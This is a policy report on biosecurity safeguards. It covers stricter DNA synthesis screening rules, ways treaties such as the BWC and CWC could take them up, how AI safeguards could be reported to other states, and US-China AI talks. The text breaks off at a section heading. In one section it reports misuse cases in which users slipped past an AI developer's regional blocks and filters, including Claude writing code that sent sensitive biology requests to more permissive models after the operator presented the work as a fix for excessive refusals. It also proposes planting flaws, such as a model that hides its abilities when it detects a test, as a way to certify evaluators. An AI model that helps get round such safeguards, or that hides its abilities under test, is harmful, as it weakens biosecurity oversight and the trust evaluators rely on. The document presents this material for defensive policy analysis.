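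To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, whereas the earlier framework used 200-nucleotide stretches. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A new machine must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

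The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run adversarial tests on both the screening software and the suppliers. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. The testing is the biggest improvement for treaty purposes, because another government has far more reason to trust a test result than a company's own claim that it complies.

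A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities will have a strong reason to police their own purchasing.

*Science*'s report on the policy quotes three specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes it but says that key terms remain vague and that the policy will give institutions' biosafety officers much extra work. Gronvall worries about the benchtop machines already in use, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them.

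All the critics object to the policy's limited coverage. It does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and it has no force abroad. Its text encourages "applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for enforcing this. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This gap matters because the US duty under Article IV of the BWC covers everyone on US territory, whether or not they receive federal money.

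NIST's duties also depend on available funding. Endy notes that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and does not know whether it will get the money. If the money is late, there could be too few approved suppliers by October 2027, when laboratories will be legally required to buy from them. The government would then have to postpone the rule or approve suppliers it had not properly tested.

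### The bills in Congress

Two bills are meant to close the coverage gap. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), in January 2026, and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar has joined him. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would apply to every supplier that sells to US customers and would introduce audits and adversarial testing.

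House members introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. The merged law would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and would also apply to their foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years.

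Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. A federal law would last longer than the present policy, which any future president can rewrite. A state law is a weaker substitute. Gammack credits California for its proposal, AB 1864, but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

### What a flag costs: an illustration

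Any common standard must specify how sensitive the screening should be. Suppliers do not appear to publish their flag rates or review costs, so every input in this example is an assumption.

A supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 20 come from people who should not have the material. The rest are harmless. An employee spends two hours reviewing each order that the screening software flags, at $100 an hour. The supplier can use its current software at an ordinary setting or a more sensitive one, or it can buy better software.

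| | Ordinary setting | Sensitive setting | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless orders flagged | 1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Bad orders flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Total flags | 1,018 | 3,018 | 319 |
| Flags that are bad orders | 1 in 57 | 1 in 159 | 1 in 17 |
| Hours of review | 2,036 | 6,036 | 638 |
| Cost of review | $203,600 | $603,600 | $63,800 |

Even at the ordinary setting, the reviewer clears 56 harmless orders for each bad one. Bad orders are so rare that this would happen even with very good software. If only one order in 100,000 were bad, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be a true positive.

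The sensitive setting flags one more bad order and costs another $400,000. A government might think that worth paying, given the harm one order could lead to. But if the supplier doesn't hire the extra staff and keeps the same 2,036 hours of review, each flag gets about 40 minutes instead of two hours. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 10% of the bad orders they see when they have two hours for each flag, and 20% when they have 40 minutes. The ordinary setting then stops about 16 bad orders, and the sensitive one only about 15.

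Setting only a minimum catch rate would push suppliers towards this mistake, while limiting only false flags would reward software that misses dangerous sequences. A sensible standard would measure both catch rate and false flags, and would test the whole process, including the human review.

Checking customers well in advance also saves money. Suppose that at the ordinary setting 800 of the 1,000 false flags come from customers the supplier has already vetted, and that each of these takes 15 minutes to review. Total review time falls from 2,036 hours to 636, and the cost falls to $63,600, about as much as with the better software. The saving depends on vetted customers being trustworthy. They usually will be, but not always, so the supplier shouldn't approve their orders without review.

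The American move to 50 nucleotides will probably raise everyone's costs at first. It brings more orders into screening, and a short stretch of DNA is more likely than a long one to resemble something dangerous by chance. Gronvall pointed out years ago in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper* that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because each near-match takes up a highly paid employee's time. At the ordinary setting, review adds about $2 to the average order, which is trivial for a long gene but noticeable for a short fragment on which the supplier earns little.

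### Keeping the standard up to date

In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The companies behind the software issued fixes before the paper appeared. A standard needs updating as such flaws are found, because a supplier that passed a test in September 2025 could have held a valid certificate for software with a known flaw.

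The speed of the repair also shows that a treaty should leave out the technical details. The new American policy calls for its own review at least every four years, which is little better than the BWC's five-year cycle. NTI's proposed two-year cycle would be better but still far slower than the companies were. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early article in Issues in Science and Technology, opposed regulation because rules are slow to write and hard to change. It preferred voluntary guidelines with government support, but Gammack's complaint about the honour system shows what was wrong with that solution. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by putting the duty to screen in law and leaving the technical details to an agency, as they would for AI tests.

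An update also needs instructions that suppliers can follow. The American framework was due to change on 13 October 2026, from catching sequences that resemble something on a government list to catching sequences whose function makes them dangerous. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that the promised guidance on how to comply had not appeared. The White House replaced the framework the following month.

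An international standard should therefore specify how well screening software must perform, instead of requiring a particular program or list of sequences. National laboratories would hold a shared set of test sequences in confidence, add to it as methods change, and retest each supplier's software perhaps twice a year, with certificates that expire. NIST has already produced test data that others can build on, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using NIST's benchmarks, which measure what a screening system can do. Each country could keep its own list of sequences of concern. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a list maintained by the other's agencies, but both could agree that software should catch a given share of a common test set.

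Someone has to pay for this. The Hindustan Times article suggests that India could offer small suppliers hands-on support with open-source screening, as a low-cost public service like its digital payments system. It also says that the body helping a supplier should not grade it too. This seems right, and it rules out giving both jobs to IBBIS or any other organisation that distributes the software.

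Governments should publish the list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need, but privately exchange the names of suppliers that fail screening tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A treaty body that named every supplier that failed a test would work against this last goal.

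### How a treaty could use the standard

BWC members could adopt a common standard in three ways, which differ mainly in what they do about suppliers that stay outside.

The easiest option is to accept screening as evidence of national implementation. A government would tell other members which law requires screening, what share of its suppliers the law covers, and how its suppliers scored as a group on the common tests. It could put this in its yearly CBM report, which already has a section on national laws. The review conference could agree on what such a report should contain without an amendment. It might also agree that members will accept each other's assessments, so that a supplier certified in India wouldn't need to be certified again in Germany. The Hindustan Times article recommends that India propose this kind of mutual recognition in 2027, together with a common minimum standard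 and help for developing countries.

Under this method, a supplier in a country that does not require screening carries on as before. Other members can see that the country has reported nothing and ask why. But a country with no DNA suppliers would submit the same blank report as a country with ten careless ones, so each member should also state how many suppliers it has.

Members could instead refer to the *ISO standard*. The conference could adopt a sentence such as "Measures under Article IV include requiring suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to meet ISO 20688-2 or a standard of at least equal performance." This would save diplomats from negotiating technical details they don't understand, and would give every member the same text to copy into its law. The equal-performance option would let the United States keep its own system.

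The drafter has to decide which version of the standard the sentence refers to. Citing the 2024 edition would bind members to a text that is already becoming outdated. Citing the standard "as revised" would keep the reference current, but governments would be accepting future text they have not seen, which some parliaments do not allow. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so even an "as revised" reference would need the more frequent performance tests alongside it. A smaller problem is that ISO sells its standards, and a government can hardly ask a small supplier to obey a document the supplier has to buy. Members should pay to make the standard free to read.

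A reference to ISO affects suppliers in non-member states only through their customers. Such a supplier could seek certification because careful buyers ask for it, but it would have no reason to if its buyers don't care about screening.

*Market access rules* put more pressure on such companies. Each participating country would allow its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that meet the standard, wherever those suppliers are. A foreign company that did not screen would lose those sales. Hopkins expects American rules of this kind to spread screening around the world through economic incentives, with no need to wait for diplomacy. The new US policy already works this way for federally funded buyers, and S. 3741 would extend it to the whole American market.

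The effect depends on how much business a supplier would lose by not complying. If the United States, the EU and Britain all adopted such rules, any company that wanted to export to them would have to comply. Companies that sell only at home, or to other countries without rules, could ignore them. This would leave a large gap if most of China's suppliers were among them. If every supplier outside China screened its orders but none in China did, coverage would reach only 66%, short of Sentinel Bio's target of 80%.

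Importing and exporting countries might also suspect that the rules were protectionist, particularly while Washington is restricting Chinese biotechnology firms for other reasons. A common standard would help to ease that suspicion. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical requirements on any suitable international standards, and national security is a legitimate aim. A country that shut out a supplier for failing a test based on an ISO standard would therefore have a much better defence than one that used its own test. The test would have to be open to suppliers from every country on the same terms, with a deadline for the result and a way to appeal.

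These methods work well together, and members can adopt them at different times. A group of willing countries could begin with market access rules in 2027, using the ISO text and a shared set of tests. The review conference could recognise compliance as evidence under Article IV, which would give countries outside the group a reason to join and a way to report their actions. Suppliers that serve only local customers would remain the hardest to reach. Their own governments would have to regulate them, and many would need free software, paid reviewers and some years of help before a rule could have much effect.

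## Reporting and checking that the safeguards work

A foreign government can check a DNA supplier by placing a test order. It can also open an account with an AI company, but it will learn only how the filters handle its own questions. It cannot see how the model performed when tested without its trained refusals, or why the company closed other people's accounts. It depends on reports for this information, which pass from the developer to a national authority, then to a treaty body, and then to other states.

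Governments can report their laws on AI safeguards through existing channels without needing anyone's agreement. Test results are worth passing on only if other states trust the tester. Reports of suspected weapons work could be the most valuable, but they are also the most likely to be wrong, so they should go to a few officials rather than to all of a treaty's members.

### What a developer can see

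Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases of worrying biological research. The users in all five cases had evaded the company's regional blocks.

The chikungunya grant application was one of them. When Anthropic investigated the blocked request, it found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that keeps no record of content. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

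A developer can therefore see a research plan before anyone has done the experiments, link accounts to one another, and sometimes identify an institution. The purpose of the research is much harder to determine. In another case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The plan was to find genes that help the virus evade the immune system, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. The classifier allowed the work because its stated focus was on weakening the virus.

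Two other cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules to find painkillers, but some of the molecules cause paralysis. Another was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. That looks suspicious, although a scientist might do it to protect unpublished results.

Anthropic does not claim any of these scientists meant harm. It points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in such a programme could answer every question about his intentions honestly and still be helping to make a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological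 weapons*.

The remaining case is the best evidence that safeguards can limit the help a researcher gets. A scientist working on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, but it withheld the details an outsider would need to check this.

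### What to pass on and what to hold back

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques, partly because naming the scientists or their laboratories could put them in danger. A reporting scheme would need similar rules at each step.

| Step | What to pass on | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to national authority | Full test results, safeguards in force, serious incidents, and suspects' identities where the law allows | Model weights, and data on customers unconnected with an incident |
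| National authority to treaty body | Laws, number of models tested, who tested them, summary results, number of incidents | Test questions, ways around filters, names of users and institutions |
| Treaty body to all members | Laws, totals and trends | Anything that shows which model or filter is weakest |
| One state to another, privately | A specific concern, with enough evidence to investigate it | Technical details of the suspected work, and how the company detected it |

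The national authority needs the most information because it can order a developer to make changes. It should be able to see the prompts that got past a filter, but its officials could read them at the developer's office instead of keeping a copy.

Even a table of scores can be hazardous, because it can show an attacker which stage of making a weapon the model is most useful for. Treaty partners need only a conclusion, such as "Tests could not rule out that the model would seriously help a novice, so the developer has applied its stronger safeguards."

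A drafter should assume that anything sent to all members of the BWC or the CWC will reach a weapons programme, even if it is marked "members only". Nearly every state belongs to both treaties, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, since developers already publish much about their safeguards. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has headings for real-time filters, later monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who find flaws, and the security of model weights. A regulator could use these headings in a reporting form that developers could complete without revealing secrets. The CWC also has a long annex on confidentiality, and the OPCW classifies sensitive information from members at three levels.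 The BWC has no comparable system.

Totals can mislead even when they are accurate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but this figure covers every kind of violation, so it can't be used to measure attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons. A count of blocked biology requests would be more relevant, but it depends on how broad the filter is. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. A narrower filter introduced in August cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A foreign official who saw only the yearly totals might think attempts at misuse had collapsed. Developers should therefore report how their filters perform on a fixed set of test requests, alongside any count.

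### Using the existing channels

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can already report AI safeguards in their confidence-building measures. Form E, on national legislation, has boxes for laws, regulations and "other measures" that cover exports, imports, laboratory safety and security, and making or possessing biological weapons. A government that requires AI developers to test their models can tick the relevant box and attach an explanation. It doesn't need other members' consent, because each state decides which of its measures to declare.

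Adding a box for AI would be much harder. In a United Nations transcript of an August 2025 meeting, a speaker says that members last changed the CBM forms in 2011, and only slightly. However, CBW Events reports that in August 2026 members provisionally agreed on the whole CBM section of their draft report, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to study it.

Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) do not file the annual reports known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites the BWC support unit's 2025 annual report, which counted 113 submissions, from about 60% of members. The public could read only 39 of them because the other 74 were restricted. Smith and colleagues found that only 60 members had reported every year since 2020,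 and that 35 had not reported once since the system began in 1987.

CBMs are also too slow for urgent warnings, though they are suitable for reporting laws and yearly summaries. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* gives an annual deadline of 15 April for information on the previous calendar year. A government that discovered a serious flaw in a model in January 2027 would not have to report it until April 2028, by which time the developer might have withdrawn the model.

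Resolution 1540 reports have no yearly deadline, and a state can send new information to the Security Council's committee at any time. The reports are a good place for a government to say that it has added a biological AI model to its export control list. According to Smith and colleagues, 185 of the 193 UN members had filed the required first report by the time of a 2022 review, but only 124 had added to it and 38 had submitted an action plan. First reports from 2004 or 2005 will not mention AI.

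CWC declarations are poorly suited to reporting on AI safeguards because they cover chemicals and the plants that make or use them, not AI models. OPCW inspectors also have no right to inspect a developer's servers. CWC members report separately to the OPCW on their national laws, and those reports are better suited to covering a rule that requires AI developers to test whether their models can help with chemical weapons. The OPCW would then have a record of the rule, but not of whether it works.

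All three routes allow an almost empty report. A ticked box next to "other measures" might refer to a strict testing law or to a speech by a minister. Governments that want to do better could agree among themselves on a two-page annex and attach it to all three kinds of report. It should state:

- which law or agreement applies, and whether it is binding;
- how many developers and models it covers;
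- how many of those models were tested before release, and by whom;
- how often the results led to stronger safeguards or a delayed launch;
- how many serious incidents developers reported to the authorities;
- which office can answer questions from other states.

A country with no AI developers would enter zero in most of these lines, which is still more informative than a blank form. The annex has to be short because, according to Smith and colleagues, states fail to report mainly because they lack staff and continuity, more than because of political resistance. The diplomats who compile a CBM already have to collect information from several ministries, and AI will often add another. Zakaria and Naik recommend aligning the CBMs with Resolution 1540 reports and with reporting under the World Health Organization's rules, so that states don't have to report the same facts twice.

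Someone also has to read the annexes. Shearer, Potter and colleagues find in *Increasing BWC Assurance through Transparency & Information Sharing* that low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis all weaken the CBMs. The BWC support unit has no mandate to analyse them. The governments that adopt the annex could therefore pair up each year and send each other written questions about their reports. This would cost little and would quickly reveal when a country had ticked a box on the basis of only a speech.

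### Testing the testers

Written questions can show that a government has a law and that someone ran the required tests, but not that the tests were any good. Chemists faced a similar problem, because a government accused of using nerve agent will not accept a laboratory report from its accuser. The OPCW therefore designates laboratories in many countries and keeps testing them.

According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, to qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation, usually to ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and must pass the OPCW's regular proficiency tests. These cover preparing and analysing samples, recording who has handled them, and reporting the results. A scientist at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, says in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that laboratories have 15 days from opening the samples to submitting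 the report. Dstl has also helped the OPCW to design a test and prepare its samples, which took months of quality checks.

OPCW (2025) invites laboratories to take part in either or both of two programmes, one for environmental samples, such as soil, and one for biomedical samples, such as blood. For the biomedical programme, a laboratory must pass two annual tests in a row, according to an Australian government scientist quoted in Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*. The organiser is also checked, as the Dutch accreditation council has accredited the OPCW's own laboratory to run these tests (OPCW, 2026).

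OPCW (2026) reports that 29 laboratories in 24 countries held the environmental designation in March 2026, after the 58th environmental test. A laboratory that fails a test may be suspended or lose its designation, and in either case the director-general stops sending it real samples. The CWC requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away for testing, so no single laboratory decides the result.

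The same procedure could be adapted to the organisations that evaluate AI models, as in the following hypothetical example.

1. **Entry.** An evaluator, which could be a government institute or a nonprofit such as SecureBio, obtains accreditation for its methods, its security and its independence from developers.
2. **Samples.** The organiser prepares six versions of a model and plants a flaw in three of them. One might have a filter that fails in a particular language, and another might hide its abilities when it detects a test.
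3. **Test.** The evaluator has 15 days to identify the flawed versions, give its evidence, and record who handled the models and the results.
4. **Scoring.** It passes if it judges at least five of the six correctly, and two passes in a row earn the designation.
5. **Renewal.** It takes a new test every year. If it fails, governments stop relying on its reports until it passes again.

An evaluator that guessed at random would pass one test about 11% of the time (7/64) and two in a row about 1% of the time. One that called every version dangerous would get only three right and fail. A good evaluator that judges each version correctly 90% of the time would pass one test about 89% of the time and two in a row about 78% of the time. More than one in five good evaluators would therefore fail to be designated on their first attempt, and a designated one would fail its yearly test about one time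 in nine, so a single failure should lead to suspension and a retest, not permanent exclusion.

The organiser can also avoid spreading dangerous knowledge by training the six versions to treat a harmless subject as forbidden, such as the recipe for an invented drink, and asking evaluators to find out which versions reveal it. Checking whether evaluators understand biology and chemistry would require a separate test with tighter security.

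The analogy with chemistry has a serious limit. The OPCW knows what is in each bottle because it put it there, but nobody knows exactly how much a model would help a real attacker. Passing would show that an evaluator can find planted flaws, which is useful evidence of its skill, but not that it judges danger correctly. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Checking states is a different task

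Proposals to use AI for "verification" can easily confuse finding out whether a state has a biological weapons programme with finding out whether an AI developer's safeguards work. BWC members have been arguing about the first task for decades, and a drafter should not let that dispute delay work on checking safeguards.

In 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts to study verification methods. They then spent much of the decade negotiating a binding protocol that included declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not increase confidence that states were complying and would put national security and business secrets at risk. Members did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022.

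In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". After the BWC session that December, Georgetown Security Studies Review described information on the plan as "still sparse". The pledge does not specify who would run the system, what data it would use or what would happen after it raised an alarm.

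American diplomats have also been wary of binding rules. CBW Events reports that at the August 2026 session, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. The Dutch diplomat leading the small group on the subject reported that members were still divided over what a planned working group on verification should discuss, and whether its results could be legally binding. By the last day they had agreed on almost all the topics, partly by borrowing wording from Article I. A purely voluntary system probably could not *enforce* the treaty, since a government with a weapons programme could refuse to supply any data.

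AI could still help officials with smaller tasks. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year trial in which software compares CBMs with public information and flags anything odd, such as a busy laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and members could then ask the state to explain. But about 65% of the CBMs are restricted, so a system using only public data would mostly scrutinise countries that are already open. Smith and colleagues add that peaceful and banned research often look the same in the data, and that the BWC has no body to judge what the software finds.

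None of this would show whether a chatbot's filter works, and even a perfect filter would not show whether a ministry has a secret laboratory. The two kinds of checking also need different evidence. An evaluator can repeat a test on a model but cannot test a government's intentions that way. A treaty should therefore cover each kind in a separate clause, so that states that object to the use of software to judge their compliance can still accept reports on developers.

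### False accusations

The two tasks overlap when a developer's records suggest that a state is doing weapons research. Suppose an American company tells the US government that a scientist at a foreign military institute has asked for help with a dangerous virus, and the US government raises the request publicly in Geneva. The accused government cannot see the company's records. It can say that the scientist was working on a vaccine, which may be true. It can also say that someone else was using the account, which is quite possible. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application, for example, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A hostile government could even open an account in the name of a rival's institute.

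Developers' choice of whom to watch can also bias their reports. Anthropic found the 35 or so research efforts by examining a month of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", and most were ordinary civilian science. Companies are entitled to look where they expect trouble, but if American developers look mainly at America's adversaries, they will mainly accuse those countries, whatever scientists elsewhere are doing. Other BWC members would then have good reason to discount their reports.

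A developer's suspicion should therefore start an inquiry and never serve as proof. Its government should first look for evidence from another source, such as purchases or publications, and then question the suspected state privately under Article V, the BWC's article on consultation. A proposal in Georgetown Security Studies Review would give a state flagged by software the reasons and a fixed period to reply in writing, and the same procedure would suit suspicions based on a company's records. The United States and China might get answers faster through the incident channel they announced in September. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can still go to other BWC members or the Security Council. The scientist's name should be withheld for as long as possible, because he may be innocent and his own government may punish him for using a foreign model.

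### When a state cannot check what it receives

Most governments have no institute that can test a frontier model, and some BWC delegations consist of one person. Such a government cannot check for itself a report that "all covered models met the required standard". Most CWC members similarly rely on other countries' chemists, because only 24 of the 193 have an environmental laboratory designated by the OPCW. They can do so with some confidence because the laboratories belong to many different states and take the same tests.

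AI evaluation would begin with fewer countries, so other states would need a way to take part. Any treaty member could have the right to send an expert to watch a designated evaluator at work, and richer members could pay the travel costs. A group of members, perhaps ten, could ask for a second evaluator from another region to repeat a test. The developer would have to accept the repeat test to have its results reported under the treaty.

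Even two honest evaluators could reach the wrong conclusion if the developer gave them a safer version than the one it sells. Evaluators should therefore also test the public service through ordinary accounts, without warning. The developer would have to agree in advance to restore any test accounts it bans, but should not know which accounts they are until the test is over. This kind of test is the closest equivalent to a test order for DNA, and a small country could run it with a few subscriptions and a set of test requests from a designated evaluator.

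## Judging which designs Beijing and Washington could accept

Most developers of leading AI models are American or Chinese, so a hybrid design that either government rejects would miss many of the models it is meant to cover. Under the BWC's consensus rule, either government can also block a design for everyone else. Judging by their statements so far, both could accept reporting their AI safeguards in existing national reports and could probably accept exchanging test methods. A binding protocol with inspections has almost no chance at present.

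### Five tests

A drafter can put five questions to any design:

1. **Forum.** Do the two governments decide alone, or does the decision belong to the BWC's members, the UN or a standards body?
2. **Binding force.** Does the result create a legal duty, and for whom?
3. **Disclosure.** What would each government have to reveal about its companies' models or its own laboratories?
4. **Control.** Who would hold the tests, lists and software, and could that party use them to cut off another country?
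5. **Benefits.** Would countries that accept the safeguards get better access to peaceful biotechnology and AI in return?

A single refusal can stop a design that does well on the other four questions, so adding up the answers would be a mistake.

### China's record

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, who said in late September 2026 that the UN should have a central role in AI rules. He also welcomed dialogue with Washington, so China evidently sees bilateral talks as compatible with a central UN role. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

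China's official position on biological weapons is stricter than America's on both binding force and disclosure. Beijing has called for years for a legally binding BWC protocol with verification, and it blames the United States for blocking one since 2001. China risks little by asking for this while Washington refuses to negotiate, so its position is weak evidence that it would open its biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Like the United States, China admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants, which suggests that it can accept inspections of industry when its rival accepts the same ones. But it does not appear to have proposed inspections of AI developers.

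China's position on control and benefits rests largely on Article X of the BWC, which gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. It also requires them to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development when they carry out the treaty. China and many developing countries read this as a limit on export controls. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which included a complaint about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States voted against the resolution.

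This old complaint could now extend to AI. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so even a Chinese vaccine researcher doing harmless work cannot legitimately open an account. China could call this technology denial. Washington could answer that Article X does not entitle anyone to a particular company's product, and that Article III forbids members to help others make weapons. Both arguments have some merit, and BWC members have never settled how to reconcile the two articles.

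### The American record

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi disagreed on the issue at November's summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. VOA reports that Trump said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

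How much this rules out depends on the design. A new AI treaty would plainly count as global regulation, and a BWC decision that set duties for developers might count too. A national rule that Washington wrote for its own reasons and then reported to other BWC members would not count.

The administration also prefers voluntary measures for AI developers, as its White House accord of September shows. It is more willing to impose requirements on synthetic DNA. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screen, and the policy of November 2026 makes this a condition of funding. Under the same plan, officials are to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. An American delegation might therefore accept strict screening but object to a text simply because China had sponsored it.

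On disclosure, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks, said in May that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the guardrails and then take them to the world, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably suspect that any shared test would be an American one.

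### What Article X could buy

If China wants benefits and the United States wants to protect its lead, a bargain has to consist of things the United States loses little by giving away. The easiest is help with DNA screening, such as free software, paid reviewers for small suppliers and a free copy of the ISO standard. This would make Americans safer, and most of it would go to developing countries, so Congress would have little reason to object. China could still present it as a gain, since it often claims to speak for those countries.

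Training AI evaluators from countries that have none would cost somewhat more. There is a precedent for this kind of cooperation. In July 2024 the United States supported a Chinese resolution, adopted by the General Assembly, on building poorer countries' capacity in AI.

Vetted access to hosted models would be harder to offer. A government could ask developers to let approved public health institutes abroad use models for vaccine work under monitoring. American companies might agree to this for an institute in Kenya, but they block Chinese users for reasons that go well beyond biology. China most wants relief from export controls, which is also the benefit it is least likely to get.

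The BWC's planned body on international cooperation would be the natural place for such offers. But sponsors should keep the offers separate from the text on AI safeguards, or any member could hold up the safeguards until it received more help.

### The talks between the two governments

The official opening came at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where AsiaOne reports that the two sides discussed a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was ready to discuss common dangers. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side proposed an alert system and kept chip export controls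 out of the discussion.

The two presidents announced the result a few days later, and each government published its own wording. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet as saying that they established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments but uses the term "AI" throughout. Both accounts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither contains a duty to test, restrict or report anything.

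The difference in terms comes from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording". Each side could therefore keep its own term in its own version. This works for a press release, but in a text on biology, a reader could take "super intelligence" to mean only the largest general-purpose models and leave out a small model trained on viral sequences. A drafter should name biological AI models explicitly, whichever term the governments prefer.

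In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than either September text. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state agency, but HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) and Mint report the same expectation. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. His statement about testing is the best official evidence for any of the designs, but it is one side's expectation, and Beijing does not appear to have confirmed it publicly.

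Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control. Bessent announced the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither account shows whether officials exchanged test methods.

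Whether a design is accepted also depends on which officials discuss it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Treasury and trade officials can discuss how to test a model, but arms control diplomats handle the BWC. Unless some of those diplomats join the dialogue, a government's delegation in Geneva could easily object to an idea that its own officials agreed to there.

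### Whether biological weapons were on the agenda

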